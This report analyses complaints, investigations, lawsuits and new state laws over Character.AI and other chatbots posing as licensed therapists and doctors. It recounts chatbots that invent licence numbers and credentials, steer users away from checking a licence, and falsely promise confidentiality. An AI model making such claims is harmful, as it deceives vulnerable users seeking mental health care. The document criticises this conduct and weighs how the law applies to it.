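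On 10 June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, and 21 allies sent a broader complaint to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, DC. Their complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), accuses Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a similar tool for making chatbots. Because it only requested an investigation, the recipients had no duty to act on it.

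The most popular therapy Character the groups found on Character.AI was "Therapist", which had 46 million interactions and the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist". It appears to be the one Garcia's lawyers had described as having at least 27.4 million chats. "Trauma therapist" had more than 800,000 interactions, and "Zoey", also billed as a licensed trauma therapist, had more than 33,000. The groups counted around sixty others. One therapy chatbot on Meta's service had 2 million interactions.

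The "Therapist" chatbot opened by claiming to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. Its creator may have written that greeting, but the model presumably wrote the answers that followed. When the testers asked for its licence number, it said that its code of ethics forbade disclosure and that giving the number could lead to lawsuits against it. The groups say this was false. The answer is particularly bad because it discourages users from checking the licence number, the one check that would show the chatbot isn't licensed.

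The groups also made a trauma therapist and stated in its description that it was unlicensed, but the Character told them that it had a North Carolina licence, number 5255. They looked up the number with the state's social work board and found no licence holder. This is better evidence of whether such claims come from the model or the creator than the tests in Garcia's complaint, because the model invented a credential that the creator had ruled out. The test was somewhat leading, though, because the user said they were glad to have found "a licensed therapist" before the Character claimed to be one.

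Meta's chatbots made similar claims. One claimed to be licensed in Washington, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions, and offered a link for checking its licences, but the linked page did not exist.

The Consumer Federation and its allies added an argument about privacy that the *A.F.* lawyers had not developed. The "Therapist" chatbot told a tester that anything the tester shared would be confidential unless a court or other legal process required disclosure. Yet Character.AI's privacy policy lets the company use chats to train models, develop products and market its services. This may be the strongest part of the complaint. The company can call a chatbot's imaginary degree fiction, but users' messages and the company's use of them are real. The argument also doesn't depend on showing that the therapy was bad.

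The groups also documented that the company sent them emails promoting ten therapist Characters in the 18 days after they stopped using the app. It did so even though its terms barred users from submitting content that sought to give medical advice. A company that advertises these Characters can't easily claim to be a passive host. The groups said the company did show its new warning, "This is not a real person or licensed professional", beside "Therapist", but in smaller type than the tagline, and that the warning disappeared after the first few messages.

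The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented the families in the lawsuits, also signed the complaint. The groups cited the Florida ruling but overstated it, saying it had settled that the First Amendment does not cover chatbot output. They also quoted a passage about false professional status from the *A.F.* complaint but misattributed it to "Smith v. Character.AI, Inc.", which they described as a Florida case. These mistakes don't affect the test results, which regulators could check for themselves.

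### Texas and the FTC

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating Character.AI on 12 December 2024, three days after A.F. sued, as part of an inquiry into how 15 companies handled children's privacy and safety. On 18 August 2025 he sent Meta and Character.AI civil investigative demands about the therapy claims. Such demands compel a company to produce documents and answers before any lawsuit.

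Paxton was investigating whether the companies had deceptively marketed their chatbots as mental health tools. He said that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals, made up qualifications and promised confidentiality while the companies logged and used the conversations. He can use a demand to obtain internal records that the families never obtained in open court, though a demand is not a finding that anyone broke the law. An attorney general can also sue under the DTPA without proving that a particular child relied on the deception, which removes the main weakness in J.F.'s claim.

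Paxton's choice of companies and emphasis on confidentiality closely match the Consumer Federation complaint of two months earlier. His office was among the complaint's recipients, but he credited neither it nor the *A.F.* suit in his announcement, so any influence is an inference. Another likely prompt was a Reuters report, published four days before the announcement, that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children.

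The FTC opened its own inquiry on 11 September 2025. It ordered Character Technologies, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It also asked how they develop and approve characters and what they disclose to users. The FTC can study an industry this way without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry was broader than the APA's request, and chatbots' false claims to be licensed were not its main subject.

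In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. Nolan lists the FTC inquiry among the pressures on the company at the time. If the age checks work, the ban should keep most minors away from the therapist Characters, but it does not protect adults, who may also believe that a "licensed" Character has a licence.

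## Pennsylvania's lawsuit and the new state statutes

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot's conversation with a state investigator. The investigator was an adult who had not been injured, and the state did not ask for money. It claimed only that the company had broken the state's medical licensing law. The case therefore avoids most of the questions about belief and loss that complicated the families' suits.

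### The investigator and "Emilie"

The State Board of Medicine, part of the Pennsylvania Department of State, sued in the Commonwealth Court, which hears many cases involving the state government. The department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator tested Character.AI. He opened a free account in Harrisburg with his government email address, made a character to represent himself in chats, and searched for "psychiatry". From the many results he chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, Emilie had about 45,500 user interactions.

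He told Emilie that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

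This is stronger evidence of a false licence claim than the "Psychotherapist" transcript in the Texas suit, where the tester never asked about a Texas licence. It is also easier to tell who wrote the claim. A user may have written "Doctor of psychiatry", but the company's model almost certainly made up the licence number, since it gave the number in answer to a question about a particular state.

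*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a similar test of other companies' chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA. A reporter identified ten popular companion and role-play chatbots, presented made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. Where a site had no suitable doctor, the reporter wrote a description to create one. Some of these chatbots were therefore following an instruction to play a doctor, though asking for a fictional doctor doesn't necessarily mean asking for a fake licence number.

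### What the state has to prove

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth" as authorised to do so. Using a title such as "physician" can be enough to violate the act. The board can ask a court for an injunction, and "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured".

Under that clause, Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that anyone believed the licence was real, which was the hardest part of the families' cases. Garcia's therapist allegation was weak partly because she hadn't alleged that her son believed it. Licensing laws are meant to stop unqualified people before they hurt anyone, and they would work badly if the state had to wait until a patient was harmed. The investigator presumably knew he was talking to software, but that doesn't defeat the claim.

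The state still has to show that the company did what the act forbids. The petition accuses it of "allowing" a Character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor, and elsewhere of practising medicine "through the use of" its AI system. The second accusation is stronger, because the act forbids people to practise medicine or hold themselves out as doctors, and a company that merely allows someone else's false claim may not have done either. Pennsylvania's lawyers could strengthen their case by stressing that no one else was in the conversation, since Emilie's creator was absent and a chatbot is not a person whom the state can license or prosecute.

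Context could also matter, because an actor who says "I'm a doctor" in a television drama doesn't break the Medical Practice Act. Nobody takes the line as an offer of treatment. Character Technologies can argue that "You are her patient" sets up a scene in the same way, and that the investigator joined in with a character of his own. But a chatbot, unlike a television doctor, can ask users about their symptoms and offer to assess them. The investigator also asked questions that a real patient would ask.

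The company publicly made roughly the fiction argument, saying that its user-made Characters are fictional and intended for entertainment, and that every chat carries a disclaimer. The petition does not mention any disclaimer, which is surprising because the company was bound to raise it. The disclaimer has the same weakness here as in the Texas tests, and it may matter even less because the act contains no general exception for someone who claims a licence but warns the public elsewhere not to believe the claim.

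The company could also defend itself under Section 230, which protects it from liability for other people's content and can block civil suits by states as well as by private plaintiffs. That defence would be strongest for Emilie's description, if a user wrote it, and weakest for the licence number.

In its petition, the state asks the court to order the company to stop the unlawful practice of medicine. Governor Shapiro's administration announced that the state was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case was pending. Under the act, a court that finds a violation "shall enjoin" the company, which leaves it little room to issue only a warning. The petition doesn't specify how the company should comply. The company could delete every Character with a medical title, or it could keep the fictional doctors but stop them from claiming real licences or offering real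 assessments. An order requiring only the second option would address the worst of the conduct and be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge.

No ruling on the petition was publicly known by early December 2026, so the case shows how a state can frame the claim but not yet whether a court will accept it.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania had never before sued a chatbot's owner over medical content. *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws Against Character.AI* (2026) says the Consumer Federation of America had filed a complaint the previous June asking every state to investigate such chatbots. Pennsylvania's petition cites neither that complaint nor the families' lawsuits. The state credits its own task force, which it set up in February 2026 to look for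 AI systems doing work that requires a licence.

### Kentucky's wider case

Kentucky sued four months before Pennsylvania. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 8 January in Franklin Circuit Court, names the company and both founders and invokes the state's consumer-protection law. Fake professionals are a small part of the complaint. Its introduction concentrates on suicide, self-harm, sexual content and drug use, then adds that "self-titled" psychologists, therapists and doctors give minors mental health advice "without any professional degree". The state uses these Characters as one more example of how the product is less safe than its maker claimed. It also quotes a company help page that told users, "Characters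 are good at pretending to be real". The state can use that line as proof that the pretence was deliberate, though the company can call it a candid warning. Kentucky's broader approach lets it attack the whole design of the app, but requires much more evidence than Pennsylvania's single transcript.

### What the bankruptcy changes

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that creditors must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the buyer.

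A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company over past conduct. A family with an unsettled claim would normally have to submit it to the bankruptcy court and share whatever money is left with other creditors. The stay does not ordinarily protect other defendants, such as the founders or Google.

Governments get an exception when they enforce laws that protect the public. Pennsylvania can therefore keep seeking an injunction, and Kentucky can generally continue its case and ask its court to set a penalty. But the exception doesn't let a state collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. This limit has little effect on Pennsylvania because it asked only for an injunction.

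The sale is a bigger threat to Pennsylvania's case than the stay. An order against Character Technologies will do little good if another company is running Emilie, and the new owner may argue that it bought the app free of the old dispute. Buying the app doesn't exempt the new owner from the licensing law, however, and the state can sue it if its chatbots keep inventing medical licences.

On 14 October, before the sale, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice listing nine conditions for any buyer (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). One was to remove Characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. Another, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), was to stop making misleading claims about whether Characters are human. These two conditions closely match the two impersonation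 allegations the families made in 2024.

The attorneys general attached the *A.F.* complaint to their notice, along with the Pennsylvania and Kentucky filings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states began investigating after Garcia's 2024 wrongful-death suit. According to the notice, these investigations had found possible violations involving chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and talks with the company had not produced an agreement before it filed for bankruptcy.

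The notice imposed no obligations. *Explaining notice of interest* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a filing as a way for states to tell the judge and bidders what they care about and keep their right to object later. The possible violations mentioned in the notice are the states' own findings, and no court has tested them.

By November, the dispute was mostly about data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* lists 41 states and the District of Columbia, whose attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chat histories. Texas, whose attorney general had been investigating Character.AI's therapy claims since 2025, is not on the list. The objecting states said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts and that the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data. At their urging, the court ordered that a privacy ombudsman be appointed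 to examine the sale.

This strengthens the earlier complaint about false promises of confidentiality. A real therapist's duty of confidentiality would restrict what happened to patients' records if the practice closed, but here users' chats were among the assets offered.

The company announced the winning bids on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and Disney bid $20 million for a package that includes a licence to some of the company's technology. Smirks and Pangs will get adult users' accounts and chat histories but not those of under-18s, though this does not protect children whom the company has mistaken for adults. In the announcement, the company promises "high safety and privacy standards" but does not mention therapist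 or doctor Characters. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

### What the new statutes forbid

Pennsylvania is applying a law written for human doctors. Other states have passed laws that deal with chatbots directly, using three approaches. California's AB 489 bans false suggestions that a chatbot is licensed. Illinois bans AI therapy, even if the chatbot discloses that it is a machine. Nevada bans both. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they aren't human, and a second California law, SB 243, requires disclosure from companion chatbots in general.

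| Law | Main rule | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 (2025) | No terms or phrases implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice | Companies that develop or deploy the AI | The licensing board for the profession | Existing licensing-law remedies; each use of a banned term is a separate violation |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | No therapy offered to the public, by AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Individuals and companies, with further limits on licensed therapists' use of AI | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
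| Nevada AB 406 (2025) | No claim that an AI is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care; no AI built to provide such care | AI providers, with separate rules for schools and clinicians | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, including when a user asks; limits on advertising and on selling users' data | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
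| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users, through private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

AB 489 fits Emilie's answers very well because it covers what an AI says in operation as well as how the company advertises it. Nevada's law also covers an AI that calls itself a psychiatrist or doctor, but its rule on chatbot statements applies when the provider "knowingly" causes or programs them. Character Technologies could reply that it never programmed Emilie to claim a licence, but after several lawsuits over the same behaviour, it would struggle to argue that it didn't know.

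In Illinois, a case would depend mainly on whether the company had offered therapy, and the fake licence would hardly matter. A chatbot that discusses a user's depression and proposes an assessment comes close to offering therapy. The Illinois act exempts self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy, so it probably allows a general-purpose chatbot to talk sympathetically about a bad week, but the line between support and therapy will be hard to draw.

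Utah's law would do the least about Emilie. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or treat a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Even then, the investigator asked whether Emilie had a licence, not whether it was human. A notice that the Character is an AI might satisfy the duty to disclose even if the chatbot still gave a false licence number. The law would, however, clearly forbid a mental health chatbot from answering "I am a real person".

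All these statutes put the duty on the company rather than the user who makes a Character, which removes some of the uncertainty about who held the chatbot out as a licensed professional. They can't override Section 230, because it is a federal law.

More states have since acted. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" oversimplifies some of these laws. Tennessee's 2026 statute forbids companies to advertise or represent an AI as a qualified mental health professional, which is closer to California's rule against false credentials than to the Illinois ban. Pennsylvania's governor has also asked, in his 2026–27 budget proposal, that companies be required to remind users periodically that no human is on the other side of the screen.

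SB 243 is the new statute most clearly linked to the families' lawsuits. Garcia testified for the bill, and its author, State Senator Steve Padilla, cited her son's death in arguing for it. The text of the other four laws in the table mentions neither *Garcia* nor *A.F.* Utah passed its law in March 2025, before any judge had ruled in either case, so it can't have been a response to the Florida decision.

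SB 243 is also the only one of the five laws that relies mainly on lawsuits by users for enforcement. Under the others, a family that finds a chatbot posing as a therapist on a child's phone mostly has to report it and hope that an agency acts, or use the new law to support a claim under an older one.

### Is a ban on AI therapy a ban on speech?

Talk therapy consists of words, so a law that restricts it may restrict speech. The Supreme Court strengthened that objection in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged a Colorado law that forbade therapists to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law restricted speech based on viewpoint when applied to Chiles's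 conversations with clients, and that the lower courts had not reviewed it strictly enough.

A company that sells AI therapy can use this reasoning to challenge Illinois's law. If a counsellor's advice remains speech even though the state licenses counsellors, Illinois can't defend the law just by calling therapy a treatment. Users may also have a right to hear what a chatbot says about their problems. The Florida court accepted that Character Technologies could assert such a right for its users, though it declined to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech.

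But *Chiles* doesn't necessarily invalidate the Illinois law. Colorado allowed counsellors to express one view about a client's identity and forbade the opposite view, whereas the Illinois law applies whatever opinion the chatbot gives. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law regulating therapists' speech would raise a harder question. Chiles also had a licence and did not dispute the state's power to require one. A state can argue that it is regulating who may treat patients rather than what they may say. That argument is reasonable, but it becomes weaker as the definition of "therapy" expands to cover ordinary conversation.

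Punishing a false claim to hold a licence doesn't suppress any view about depression or how to treat it, because "I am licensed in Pennsylvania" is a statement of fact that anyone can check. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is a lie. The main opinion, though, distinguished false claims that people make to obtain money or something else of value.

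The company could argue that it gained nothing from the lie because Emilie was free to use. The state could answer that the company profits from the time, data and subscriptions of people who keep talking, and that a patient who trusts a fake psychiatrist may put off seeing a real one. Pennsylvania has alleged both that the company practised medicine and that it claimed a licence it didn't have. The second allegation is a much safer basis for a ruling, because a court could accept it without deciding how far a state may regulate a conversation about somebody's mood.
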